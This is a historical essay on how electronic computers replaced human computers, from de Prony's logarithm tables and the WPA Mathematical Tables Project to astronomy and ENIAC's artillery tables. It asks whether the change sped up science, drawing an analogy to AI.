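# How Electronic Computers Replaced Human Computers, and Whether Science Sped Up

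## Human computers and the work they did

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person. Observatories, almanac offices, armies, survey departments and aircraft laboratories paid people, who usually worked in groups, to carry out calculations by a set procedure. Historians now call them human computers to distinguish them from the machines. According to Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*, an opinion piece on automation in mathematics, the job title goes back to the 1600s and the early work included navigational tables and accounting ledgers. Twentieth-century employers included the telephone company AT&T, one of the six places that Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) covers. Electronic computers are programmable machines that calculate with electronic circuits and run long sequences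 of operations without human intervention. They took over the arithmetic from the 1940s onward and ended the occupation within about a generation.

Research work rarely passes so completely from people to machines, which is why this case interests economists who wonder whether artificial intelligence will speed up science by doing researchers' work. Aldighieri and Malpassi make the comparison with AI in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, a study of early computers at American universities. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on what human computers did.

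A computing office divided its work into stages. A mathematician chose the formulas. A planner, who might be the same mathematician, broke them into columns of arithmetic on a worksheet, so that each box needed one operation on numbers already in other boxes. Human computers then filled in the boxes, which took most of the hours but required the least mathematics. Somebody else checked the results, because one wrong digit near the top of a column can make everything below it wrong.

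### De Prony's tables

In 1793 the French revolutionary government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran its land-survey office, for new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. The metric reform had divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, so the old trigonometric tables no longer fitted, and the government also wanted the new tables to serve as a monument. De Prony recalled in an 1824 lecture (*Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*) that he could not hope to live long enough to finish the job by the methods of earlier table-makers. He said he then opened a copy of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, at the passage on dividing the labor of a pin factory, and decided to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins.

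De Prony set four or five mathematicians to work on the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting values, which they wrote on the top line of large sheets ruled with 100 lines. The human computers filled the other 99 lines using only addition and subtraction, each performing 900 to 1,000 operations a day. The office did every calculation twice as a check. By his count, the finished tables held about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most 1 percent came directly from formulas. He also noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with the most limited intelligence.

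De Prony probably overstated the size of his staff. He said in the lecture that he had seventy or eighty human computers, and at another time he claimed 150 to 200. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, examined the office's pay lists and concluded that there were probably never more than 20 or 25. A rough calculation supports this estimate. Computing 400,000 values twice, at 100 correct values per person per day, would take 8,000 days of work, or 500 days for sixteen people. Roegel also disputes the popular story that the staff were hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work, though perhaps two or three were.

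The calculations took about three years, but the printing was never finished. The printer had set several hundred pages when the collapse of the paper currency stopped him. A later plan to share the cost with the British government failed, and the French gave up in the 1830s with the tables still in manuscript. The manuscripts were mainly used by a few other table-makers to check their own work.

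### Extending a table by differences

The method of differences let people who knew only how to add and subtract fill in a logarithm table. A table of squares works the same way. The differences between 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and each difference is 2 more than the one before. To find the next square, a person added 2 to 7 to get 9, then added 9 to 16 to get 25.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
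|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 2 |

Each first difference is a square minus the square above it, and each second difference is a first difference minus the one above it. The second difference is always 2, because n² exceeds (n − 1)² by 2n − 1, and 2n − 1 grows by 2 whenever n grows by 1. So each further line of the table takes two additions and no multiplication. For the next line, adding 2 to 11 gives 13, and adding 13 to 36 gives 49, the square of 7. For the line after that, adding 2 to 13 gives 15, and adding 15 to 49 gives 64, the square of 8.

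Every polynomial behaves this way after enough rounds of differencing (cubes have constant third differences). Over a short stretch, a polynomial approximates a logarithm or a sine closely enough to give all the digits a table needs. De Prony's planners therefore had to supply fresh starting values at regular intervals, every 200 numbers for the logarithms, and the logarithm sheets carried five columns of differences instead of two. At five additions per logarithm, 1,000 operations a day make 200 logarithms, the daily output that Louis Saget, one of the human computers, claimed when he asked de Prony for a raise.

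This procedure requires no judgment, and a set of wheels that can hold a number and add it to the next can carry it out. The English mathematician Charles Babbage built a small model of such a machine, the difference engine. In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, he reported that it had produced thirty values of x² + x + 41, whose second difference is also 2, in two and a half minutes. A friend writing down the results could barely keep ahead of the machine, and could no longer do so once the numbers reached four digits. Babbage estimated that a full-size engine would cut the staff of an office like de Prony's from 96 to 12 by replacing all the human computers. The planners who worked out the starting values would stay, along with one or two mathematicians.

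Babbage overstated the number of jobs at stake because the figure of 96 relied on de Prony's inflated count, and he never completed a full-size engine. But he was right about which jobs a machine could take. He later argued in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* that dividing mental labor lets an employer pay for only as much skill as each step requires. When a step requires almost no skill, a machine may be able to do it.

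### The Mathematical Tables Project

During the Depression, the same property made calculation a useful way to give people jobs. In January 1938 the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that hired the unemployed, opened the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. Its mathematical leader was Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate from Cornell and had been a bookkeeper at a hat store. At its height the project had about 450 staff, more than any other computing organization in the world.

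Most of the human computers only added, according to *Prehistory*, an account by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two did division. The human computers did not understand negative numbers, so they marked signs with black and red pencils. Under the rules posted on the wall, black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and anyone who had to add one of each handed the sheet to another group.

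The planners worked out the mathematics. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes in detail how this was done for the 1941 table of natural logarithms. The planners started from a table that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, had calculated and Schulze had published in 1778. Where the old table lacked a composite number, the staff added the logarithms of its factors. A large prime n cannot be factored, but n − 1 and n + 1 are even, so they can. The staff therefore averaged the logarithms of those two numbers and added 1/(2n² − 1). The rule is accurate even for a small prime such as 11, for which it gives 2.3978952, compared with a true value of 2.3978953.

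Checking took as much thought, because calculating everything two or three times was not enough. People who work on the same calculation by the same technique tend to make the same mistakes, the historian David Alan Grier explains in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America. Blanch had the staff take differences of the finished tables instead. Suppose someone has written 37 for the square of 6, so that the squares from 4 to 8 read 16, 25, 37, 49, 64. The differences between neighboring entries are 9, 12, 12, 15, and the differences between those are 3, 0, 3. They should be 2, 2, 2, so even a checker who knows nothing about squares can see that there is an error.

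The human computers did almost all of this work with pencil and paper, even though desk calculators, hand-driven or electric machines that do one arithmetic operation at a time under a person's control, were already common. NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, explains that the Works Progress Administration's purpose was to employ as many people as possible. The project is therefore much better evidence of how little human computers had to know than of how fast they could be. For secret work during the war, Blanch removed the units and physical descriptions so that her staff could not guess what problem they were solving, and they still solved it. The project outlived the Works Progress Administration, which closed it as a relief scheme in 1943, and continued in New York until 1948.

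### From logarithm tables to electronic computers

Human computers had long worked with aids, and each new aid took over part of the labor. Logarithm tables, which date from the early seventeenth century, turn multiplication into addition. The user looks up the logarithms of two numbers, adds them, and finds the number whose logarithm is that sum.

Desk calculators came next, but they spread slowly at first. The arithmometer, patented in 1820, was the first to sell in any quantity. It was as big as an upright piano, and only about 500 had been made by 1865. The keyboard machines of the 1880s sold far better. Nordhaus (2007) estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The gain per person was modest by later standards. In a comparison that the Burroughs company published in 1909, a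 clerk using one of its machines added long columns six times as fast as by hand. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan at a contest in Tokyo, taking an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, against the operator's 120.

Punched-card machines read numbers from cards and process them in batches. Herman Hollerith designed the first one to count people, and it was first seriously used in the 1890 US census. It could not subtract, multiply or divide, but in a government test it processed about one card every two seconds. Differential analyzers, which engineers built between the world wars, solved differential equations with moving mechanical parts. Aldighieri and Malpassi judge that these machines gave researchers only limited relief, because people had to keep intervening between operations and a different kind of problem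 needed different hardware. The ENIAC of 1946 was electronic and could be programmed for general purposes, and the US War Department said it was 1,000 times faster than earlier machines.

Replacement was gradual, and the old tools stayed in use beside the new ones. Nordhaus's sample includes mechanical machines from as late as 1945 and electromechanical ones from as late as 1950, although its first machines with vacuum tubes date from 1942. People still used desk calculators and slide rules to do calculations for the American space program in the 1960s. The machines also changed the work of the people who stayed. Daston (2018) argues in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that they made new demands on human intelligence and forced offices to rethink how work moved from desk to desk.

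### How much faster and cheaper

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, rated all these tools on one scale. Hand calculation is set at 1, roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. One unit of calculation is what that person does in a second. His figure for each period is the median for the machines in his sample from that period.

| Period | Speed (by hand = 1) | Cost of a million units, in 2006 dollars | Same cost in hours of wages |
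|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 | 278 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 | 53 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 | 31 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 26 | 3.2 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 0.76 | 0.071 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 0.034 | 0.0027 |
| 1970s | 75 million | 0.0006 | 0.00004 |

(Nordhaus's published table has 76.4 dollars for the 1950s. That must be a misprint, since his own growth rates imply 0.76.)

The cost of calculation began to fall much faster around 1944 or 1945. Before then, the move from skilled clerks to the desk calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had brought perhaps a tenfold improvement. After the mid-1940s, the cost fell by more than a third every year. By the 1960s, a job that had once cost 278 hours of wages cost about ten seconds' worth.

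Aldighieri and Malpassi, citing Nordhaus, say computations per second rose roughly 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970. Nordhaus does not give that figure, and the size of the increase depends on the starting machine. His medians rise about 1,750-fold from the 1940s to the 1960s and 45,000-fold from the 1940s to the 1970s, but about 160,000-fold from the machines of 1900–1939 to those of the 1960s. 100,000 is a fair round figure for the step from pre-electronic tools to the mainframes of 1970. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, and the index leaves out the labor of writing programs.

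### What "faster science" can mean

Desk calculators made human computers more productive, which economists call augmentation. Electronic computers took over the work itself, which is substitution. In *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, Weber (2021) treats the choice between augmenting and replacing people as a question of design goals. But a single machine can do both. The electronic computer replaced the human computer and helped the physicist who had planned the calculation, who still had to choose the equations and interpret the answer. The Scientific American piece points out that NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber the human computers it employed in the 1960s, though this doesn't show whether the science went faster.

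"The pace of science" can mean the time it takes to solve a given problem, the output and influence of a field, or the progress of science as a whole. As an example of the first, de Prony's office once calculated a portable edition of its tables from scratch, in duplicate, in nine days; he estimated that copying the figures from the big tables would have taken months. Economists measure a field's output and influence by counting papers and citations, but nobody has a satisfactory measure of the progress of science as a whole. A calculation can come to take a thousandth of the time without its field publishing any more, and a field can boom by drawing people from neighboring fields, which need not speed up science as a whole. Nordhaus warns against reading his trillion-fold gains as gains in welfare, because the value of one more calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost.

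Replacing human computers could have raised the pace of science in two ways. It could have made existing work cheaper, freeing people and money for other things. That gain is limited, because nobody can save more on calculation than they were spending on it. It could also have brought within reach problems that researchers knew how to solve in principle but that required too much calculation to attempt, a backlog known as latent demand. Aldighieri and Malpassi think this second effect mattered a great deal. Their clearest example is weather forecasting, where the method existed decades before a machine that could use it. By Nordhaus's figures, a calculation of ten billion units would take one person almost 1,400 years, at 2,000 working hours a year, and the median machine of the 1960s just under an hour. No one had ever hired people to do such a calculation, so automating it did not save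 1,400 years of wages.

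## Observatories and almanac offices

Astronomers needed human computers early because calculating an orbit takes an enormous amount of arithmetic once a third body is involved. Under the Sun's gravity alone, a comet would follow a simple curve. Jupiter and Saturn pull it off that curve by amounts that keep changing, and no exact formula gives the resulting path, so someone has to calculate the pulls at successive points along the orbit and add up their effects.

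The English astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758. He knew that the planets would shift the date but left the full calculation to others. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut took it on in 1757 with the astronomer Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute. They had to find the distance and pull of Jupiter and Saturn over about 150 years of the comet's motion. Lalande recalled, in a passage quoted in Cosmos' *The comet calculator*, that they calculated from dawn to dusk for six months, sometimes even during meals. Clairaut announced the result in November 1758. According to the nineteenth-century historian William Whewell, Clairaut predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun on April 13, 1759, but allowed a month's margin for error, partly because the team had worked in haste. The comet made its closest approach on March 13.

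Faster arithmetic would have helped, since the team finished only four months before the event it was trying to predict. But it could not have removed the whole error, because Uranus and Neptune also pull on the comet and nobody had discovered them yet.

### The Moon on punched cards

Every year, almanac offices calculated where the Sun, Moon, planets and brighter stars would be at fixed times, and published the results in nautical almanacs so that navigators could work out where they were. Britain's *Nautical Almanac* had relied on human computers since the 1760s, who at first worked in their own homes. In the nineteenth century, the Royal Observatory at Greenwich hired boys to process its observations.

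The Moon's position was the hardest to calculate, because the Sun constantly disturbs its orbit around the Earth. The mathematician Ernest Brown had expressed the position as a long sum of terms, each rising and falling with its own period, and had published tables of their values. To find the Moon's position on a given date, a human computer looked up each term and added them all together, which was laborious but required no judgment.

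L. J. Comrie, a New Zealander at the Nautical Almanac Office, gave the job to punched-card machines in the late 1920s. His staff put the tables onto about 500,000 cards with 20 million holes, according to History of Information's *Key Achievements of Leslie J. Comrie*. Once the cards for each date were together, the machine added them, printed the total, cleared its counters and went on to the next date. In his 1932 paper on the method, quoted by the website Columbia University Computing History, Comrie treats this automatic stopping and restarting as the most important feature. Without it, somebody would have had to stand by and intervene for every date.

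*Mechanical Calculation*, a newspaper report of a talk he gave in 1939, gives about seven months as the time for calculating the Moon's positions up to the year 2000. *Handling Figures*, a 1936 report in The Post, credits him with saving thousands of pounds and achieving "absolute accuracy". The claim of absolute accuracy goes too far, because a machine that always adds correctly still repeats any error in Brown's theory or in the punching.

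Comrie also found in 1928 that a commercial accounting machine could work as a difference engine like Babbage's. He told an audience in 1939 that he had never designed a machine and never intended to, because machines already existed that did what he needed. His methods reduced the almanac's costs and mistakes. Astronomers learned nothing new about the Moon from them, since its predicted positions still came from Brown's theory.

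### Wallace Eckert and the outer planets

By one recollection on the Columbia website, an enthusiastic account of Comrie's process first got Wallace Eckert interested in punched cards. Eckert taught astronomy at Columbia University from 1926 to 1970. In 1937 his punched-card laboratory there became the Thomas J. Watson Astronomical Computing Bureau, which IBM, the American Astronomical Society and the university sponsored as a service to astronomers everywhere. From 1940 to 1945 he ran the US Naval Observatory's almanac office, where, according to Columbia University Computing History, he used punched cards to produce the wartime air and sea almanacs.

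Once machines did the adding, copying became a more obvious source of error, since a typist or typesetter could still mistype a correct table. Eckert therefore had the *Air Almanac* for 1942–46 printed by machines that took the numbers straight from the punched cards. Columbia University Computing History describes this as almost certainly the first computer-driven typesetting. Such equipment was still scarce after the war. Eckert's laboratory produced the 1947 positions of the minor planets in two months in late 1946, but its printer had no degree sign, so a staff member had to add the signs with a steel pen. The laboratory sent out about fifteen copies.

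Eckert's largest calculation of planetary orbits ran on IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator (SSEC), a 1948 machine that combined vacuum tubes with relays. *Coordinates of 5 outer planets, 1653-2060* (Eckert, Brouwer and Clemence, 1951) gives the positions of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune and Pluto over 407 years. The positions were calculated by numerical integration, which solves an equation of motion in many small arithmetic steps instead of with a formula. The calculation starts from each planet's position and velocity on one date. It computes the gravitational pulls from the distances between the bodies, uses them to move each planet forward by a short interval of time, and repeats from the new positions.

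Extra staff do little to speed up a calculation like this. De Prony could give his logarithm sheets to twenty people at once because each sheet had its own starting values. With an orbit, nobody can begin a step until the previous one is complete. Staff can share out the five planets within a step, but the only way to finish much sooner is to do each step faster, which electronic machines could do.

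The SSEC orbits became the basis of the American and British almanacs, but their accuracy depended on the planets' masses, which astronomers get from observation. *Determination of the Masses of the Five Outer Planets* (Duncombe, Klepczynski and Seidelmann, 1970) notes that the calculation used essentially the masses of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb had determined by 1898. To improve on them, the paper analyzes observations of the five outer planets and seven minor planets. The almanacs also kept Newcomb's 1890s theories of the Sun, Mercury, Venus and Mars until 1984, with computers evaluating his tables from 1960.

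Longer calculations led to a discovery. In the NASA paper *Planetary Perturbations in Chebyshev Series*, Carpenter singles out Cohen and Hubbard, who followed the outer planets by numerical integration for more than 120,000 years. They found that Pluto and Neptune librate, which means that their positions relative to each other swing slowly back and forth. This keeps them apart even though Pluto sometimes comes closer to the Sun than Neptune does. Eckert's calculation covered 407 years, less than two of Pluto's orbits, which was far too short to show the libration. This was a clear case of latent demand, since astronomers had known the equations for centuries.

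Small teams could now do work that had once needed an office of human computers. *A View of Computers of 1952* is an astronomer's account of a tour of the new machines. During eleven weeks at Cambridge, from late May to mid-August, the astronomer used the university's EDSAC computer to calculate the motion of one minor planet over 102 years.

Electronic computers could also be more accurate, apparently because they made labor-saving shortcuts unnecessary. In *Als die Computer die Astronomie eroberten* ("When computers conquered astronomy"), the German astrophysicist Rudolf Kippenhahn describes two competing predictions of the path of the minor planet Amor, which was due to pass close to the Earth in March 1956. Experienced staff at the Astronomisches Rechen-Institut, Germany's institute for astronomical calculation, used methods that astronomers had refined over generations to save labor.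 A team in Göttingen used the G2, an electronic computer built at their own institute. They didn't need to limit the amount of arithmetic, so they solved the equations of motion directly by a textbook procedure. The two predictions disagreed, and Amor appeared closer to where the Göttingen team had predicted. The Max Planck Society, which ran the Göttingen institute, also reports that the hand calculation was inaccurate. This was only one asteroid, and both accounts come from the Göttingen side, but the explanation is plausible because labor-saving shortcuts usually sacrifice some accuracy.

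### The women at Harvard

Several dozen women at the Harvard College Observatory also held the job title "computer" in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Edward Pickering, the director from 1877, hired most of them. As *Harvard's 'Computers'* explains, they examined photographic plates of the night sky and compared stars across plates. Some of this work involved calculation, but the results that made the group famous came from inspecting the plates by eye.

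Annie Jump Cannon classified several hundred thousand stars by the pattern and strength of the dark lines in their spectra, the bands of color that a prism makes from their light. She also put the classes into the order that astronomers still use, which turned out to run from the hottest stars to the coolest. Henrietta Leavitt studied stars that brighten and fade regularly. In 1912 she showed that, among 25 of them in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a companion galaxy of the Milky Way, the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. These stars are all at nearly the same distance from the Earth, so the ones that look brighter really are brighter. An astronomer who times such a star elsewhere can therefore work out its true brightness, and from that its distance.

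The arithmetic behind Leavitt's relation would have taken very little time. Most of the work was finding the variable stars on the plates and estimating their brightness night by night, and the discovery came from noticing that the brighter stars had longer periods. Neither desk calculators nor the electronic computers that replaced them could do any of this, so faster arithmetic did not threaten people whose main job was to interpret images.

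Some computers also had more responsibility than their title suggested. Pickering put Williamina Fleming in charge of the staff who classified stars in 1886, and she hired more women, edited the observatory's publications and discovered the Horsehead Nebula, according to The Harvard Crimson. Charlotte Moore started as a computer in Princeton's astronomy department in 1920, aged 22. She went on to publish five monographs and more than 85 papers and became a leading specialist on the Sun, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Counting everyone with the title therefore overstates how much of astronomy's labor a calculating machine could take over.

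### Model stars, by hand and by machine

Astronomers can't see inside a star, so they calculate what its interior must be like. A model star is a list of the pressure, temperature, enclosed mass and energy flow at each distance r from the center. *Solving the Giant Stars Problem* (Cenadelli, 2009) sets out the equations that connect these quantities. Pressure has to support the weight of the gas above, so it changes with distance as dP/dr = −GM(r)ρ(r)/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M(r) the mass inside r and ρ(r) the density. The enclosed mass grows as dM/dr = 4πr²ρ(r). Two more equations describe the energy that nuclear reactions release and how it travels outward.

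The arithmetic is again numerical integration, with steps through the star instead of through time. It is difficult because two of the conditions apply at the surface and two at the center. Someone who starts at the surface has to guess the missing values and calculate all the way to the center to find out whether the guess was good. Until about 1960, most researchers worked from both ends and adjusted their guesses until the two solutions matched at a point in between.

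DeVorkin and Weart (1977), in *Martin Schwarzschild*, interviewed the Princeton astronomer about how he had calculated models of stars before and after electronic computers. In the 1940s and early 1950s he relied on Richard Härm, a former mathematics teacher from Estonia, who worked at a desk calculator. They used approximations that Schwarzschild knew to be wrong, because these let them rescale one solution to fit many stars. The main advance of the period still came from hand calculation. In 1952 Schwarzschild and the young observer Allan Sandage calculated how a star changes as it uses up the hydrogen in its core. Their model star grew larger and redder, swelling toward a red giant, but did not become as bright as real giants do. A few years later Schwarzschild and the British astronomer Fred Hoyle found that the 1952 model had treated the surface too crudely. With a better surface condition,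 the outer layers churned like boiling water, and the model star brightened as it should.

Cenadelli credits physical ideas with solving the red-giant problem by the mid-1950s. Astronomers had to recognize that a star's composition changes with age, bring in nuclear physics, and see that the core becomes different from the rest of the star. None of this required an electronic computer. When the British astronomer Thomas Cowling reviewed the field in 1955, he could find only one paper that had used an electronic computer on stars. Schwarzschild admitted that Cowling was right. He had by then spent many nights working on an early machine designed by the mathematician John von Neumann, with little result.

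Kippenhahn's figures for the Göttingen machines show roughly how quickly that changed. One integration from a star's surface almost to its center took five hours on the G2. The other times in the table are calculated from that figure and the machine speeds he gives.

| Means of calculation | Operations per second | One integration through a star |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a desk calculator | 0.1–0.2 | 750–1,500 hours |
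| G1 (1952) | 2 | 75 hours |
| G2 (1954) | 30 | 5 hours |
| G3 (1960) | about 4,500 | 2 minutes |

Nobody spent 750 hours doing this on a desk calculator. It would have taken more than four months of full-time work, and the starting guess might have proved wrong at the end. Schwarzschild's hand calculations were feasible because he had simplified the physics. The machines made it possible to calculate more realistic models of stars, so the table overstates how much time they saved on work that people were already doing.

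Even then, people had to watch over the machines. The Göttingen group, by then in Munich, got long runs only at night and hired students to supervise them. One night a student who was unsure which zone of the star the calculation had reached telephoned Kippenhahn's colleague Stefan Temesvary. Temesvary could tell by listening to the printer over the phone, because an asterisk took two strokes and a dot only one.

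According to Kippenhahn, industry had brought out more powerful computers by 1961, but researchers still could not follow stars much heavier than the Sun once their central fuel ran out. Such a star changes too fast to stay in balance, and the existing methods could not handle this. Louis Henyey, an astronomer at Berkeley, found a method that could. *Louis George Henyey* (Bodenheimer, 1995) explains it as an extension of Newton's method, which improves a guess by working out how fast the error changes. For example, a first guess for the square root of 2 might be 1.5. Its square is 0.25 too large, and near 1.5 the square grows three times as fast as the number, so subtracting a third of 0.25 gives a better guess, 1.4167. Another round gives 1.41422, correct to about five figures.

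Henyey divided the star into layers, guessed the values in every layer, and corrected all the guesses at once. With four unknowns per layer, 100 layers require solving 400 linked equations in each round, which is practical only on an electronic computer. He published the principle in 1959, but so tersely that few people understood it until he explained it, at Schwarzschild's request, at an international meeting in Berkeley in 1961. Several groups then wrote their own programs, and Bodenheimer describes an outpouring of new results in the 1960s.

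Henyey's own work shows that a careful computer calculation can leave out something important. In 1955 he and two colleagues used a UNIVAC at the Livermore laboratory to follow young stars as they contract and begin to burn hydrogen. They left out convection near the surface and missed the earlier part of the contraction. The Japanese astrophysicist Chushiro Hayashi found this earlier part in 1961 with a more approximate calculation. Henyey distrusted the result for several years and wanted to check it with a full numerical solution, but he had trouble getting his elaborate program to run. Other groups with simpler programs showed that Hayashi was right.

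Meanwhile Härm went from doing the calculations to running the machines that did them, and the work took more of Schwarzschild's time. In the desk-calculator years Schwarzschild could go away for six months and write to Härm once or twice. Once they had fast computers, they needed about an hour together almost every morning, because results came quickly and only Schwarzschild could decide what physics to try next. His thinking, rather than the arithmetic, now limited their progress, and he estimated that they were stuck 90 percent of the time.

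### What came sooner, and what had to wait

Electronic computers made the most difference in calculating the brief, violent stages of a star's life. In stars like the Sun, helium eventually ignites in the dense core and briefly burns out of control, which is called the helium flash. Kippenhahn writes that Schwarzschild had to give up when he reached it, but Schwarzschild remembered getting through it by hand, with a result that greatly exaggerated its violence. He agreed that nobody could have done it reliably without a large computer. By 1962 he and Härm had calculated 70 successive models in 500 hours on an IBM 650, some only two seconds apart in the star's life. Later they found a second kind of flash, which they had not expected, in a shell around the core. Their models kept becoming unstable, and they looked for a programming error until shorter time steps convinced them that the instability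 was real.

Schwarzschild said that without the machines he would have continued his research, but on heavier stars or other chemical compositions. By his account, computers led to particular results sooner and changed his choice of problems, a smaller effect than the increase in speed would suggest.

Other results depended on observation and physics. The 1952 calculation was worth attempting because Sandage had photographed a globular cluster, an old, dense group of stars, deeply enough to show its faint ordinary stars as well as its giants. For a while, models of red giants disagreed with the measured masses. The mathematician Hermann Bondi said the measurements must be wrong, and the astronomer Otto Struve largely vindicated him by observing the giant star Capella again and revising its mass.

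Sandage and Schwarzschild also used their models to estimate the cluster's age at about three billion years. They first put the uncertainty at 30 percent, until their colleague Lyman Spitzer persuaded them to allow for a factor of two. The answer was wrong by a factor of four. Schwarzschild attributed most of the error to the atomic physics they had used to describe how gas absorbs radiation, which more arithmetic could not have corrected.

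## Artillery tables and the Los Alamos calculations

Calculating the path of an artillery shell is the same kind of problem as calculating the path of a comet. Air resistance slows a shell by an amount that depends on its speed, and the speed keeps changing, so someone has to calculate the path in small steps. Gunners could not do this in battle, so they used a firing table, a booklet that listed the angle at which to set a particular gun for each range. According to *Faster, Faster*, a chapter in Paul Ceruzzi's computing history *Reckoners*, the tables also gave the shell's speed on impact and corrections for crosswinds, weather and the Earth's rotation. The US Army could not produce these tables fast enough, so it paid for ENIAC.

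### What a firing table required

To calculate a trajectory, a human computer tracked the shell's position, its horizontal velocity v_x and its upward velocity v_y. The velocities change at the rates dv_x/dt = −D·v_x/v and dv_y/dt = −D·v_y/v − g, where D is the deceleration caused by air resistance at the current speed v, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second per second.

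Suppose a shell is moving at 500 meters per second, with v_x = 400 and v_y = 300, and a table of air resistance gives D = 30 for that speed. Air resistance reduces the forward velocity by 24 meters per second every second, and air resistance and gravity together reduce the upward velocity by 18 + 9.8 = 27.8. A tenth of a second later, the velocities are 397.6 and 297.2, and the shell has moved about 39.9 meters forward and 29.9 meters up. Its speed is now 496.4, so the human computer looks up a new value of D and repeats the calculation. A 60-second flight takes 600 of these steps. The Army's staff used longer steps and more elaborate formulas, but one trajectory still took many hours of arithmetic.

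Each trajectory calculation starts from a firing angle and gives one landing point. A table had to cover many angles, several sizes of propellant charge, and changes in wind and air density. Forty angles, seven charges and ten sets of conditions, for example, would require 2,800 trajectories. U.S. Army Ordnance's *The ENIAC* (1961) adds that every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table. Because a gunner knows the range and needs the angle, the staff then had to interpolate between trajectories to find the angle for each range.

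The trajectories in a firing table are independent of one another, so the Army could calculate more of them by hiring more people, whereas extra people do little to speed up the calculation of an orbit. At the start of the war, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, had only a handful of human computers. In 1942 it opened a second unit in Philadelphia, at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC* includes recollections by several women who worked there. Lila Todd, one of the first supervisors, came from Aberdeen in a group of six and saw the unit grow to eight sections, with about 80 women and three men. Kathleen McNulty remembered about 100 women working in two shifts, each continuing the trajectories the previous shift had left unfinished.

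The unit soon ran out of women with mathematics degrees to hire, so it hired graduates in other subjects, and later women with only high-school mathematics, and trained them itself. McNulty had a mathematics degree but had never heard of numerical integration. The thick textbook her supervisors gave her was not much help. She learned the job once somebody gave her a calculator and showed her, step by step, how to fill in the sheets. *Before the ENIAC* (Polachek, 1997) reports that the backlog kept growing despite the hiring.

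### How much time ENIAC saved

Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961) gives the most specific figures. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute a trajectory with a 60-second flight, the differential analyzer took 15 minutes, and ENIAC took 30 seconds. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives the same figure for ENIAC but 12 hours for the desk calculator. Ceruzzi gives about 20 minutes for the analyzer and says only that people took at least several hours. Some of the disagreement may come from different flight lengths, since a shorter flight takes fewer steps to compute. Weik's figures are probably the best because he worked at the Army's laboratory and specifies the flight time, although two of the officers who had sponsored ENIAC helped him write the article.

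For a table of 3,000 trajectories, these figures give the following totals.

| Means of calculation | One trajectory | 3,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a desk calculator | 12–20 hours | 36,000–60,000 hours |
| Differential analyzer | 15–20 minutes | 750–1,000 hours |
| ENIAC, running time only | 30 seconds | 25 hours |
| ENIAC, with one day of set-up | | 49 hours |
| ENIAC, with two weeks of set-up | | 361 hours |

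A hundred people each working 48 hours a week would have needed 7.5 to 12.5 weeks. The analyzer, running two shifts six days a week, would have taken 8 to 10 weeks, not counting set-up time or breakdowns.

The last two rows matter because ENIAC had no stored list of instructions at first. To give it a new problem, the staff had to connect its units with cables and set banks of switches by hand. In *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope quote Fritz, who worked on ENIAC at Aberdeen, comparing this to designing a special-purpose computer for each problem. Ceruzzi says set-up took at least a day for a typical problem. Weik says it took weeks, but his figure includes checking.

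With a day of set-up, ENIAC would still have finished a firing table about fifteen times as fast as the differential analyzer, but with two weeks it would have been only about twice as fast. For a single trajectory, a day of set-up would have made it slower than one person with a desk calculator. Firing tables suited ENIAC well because the equations stay the same from gun to gun, so the staff could leave most of the cables in place and change only the data. A scientist who wanted to try a new equation every week would have gained much less.

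In 1948 the laboratory permanently rewired ENIAC so that programmers could enter instructions by turning switches. This cut the set-up time to a few hours but made the machine about six times slower, partly because it could no longer carry out several operations at once. If set-up fell from 24 hours to three, the change saved time on any problem that had previously run for less than about four hours. The laboratory accepted slower arithmetic because arithmetic no longer held up most of its work. Unreliability also limited ENIAC, which had about 18,000 vacuum tubes. In its first years at Aberdeen, it ran without error for only short periods between long breakdowns.

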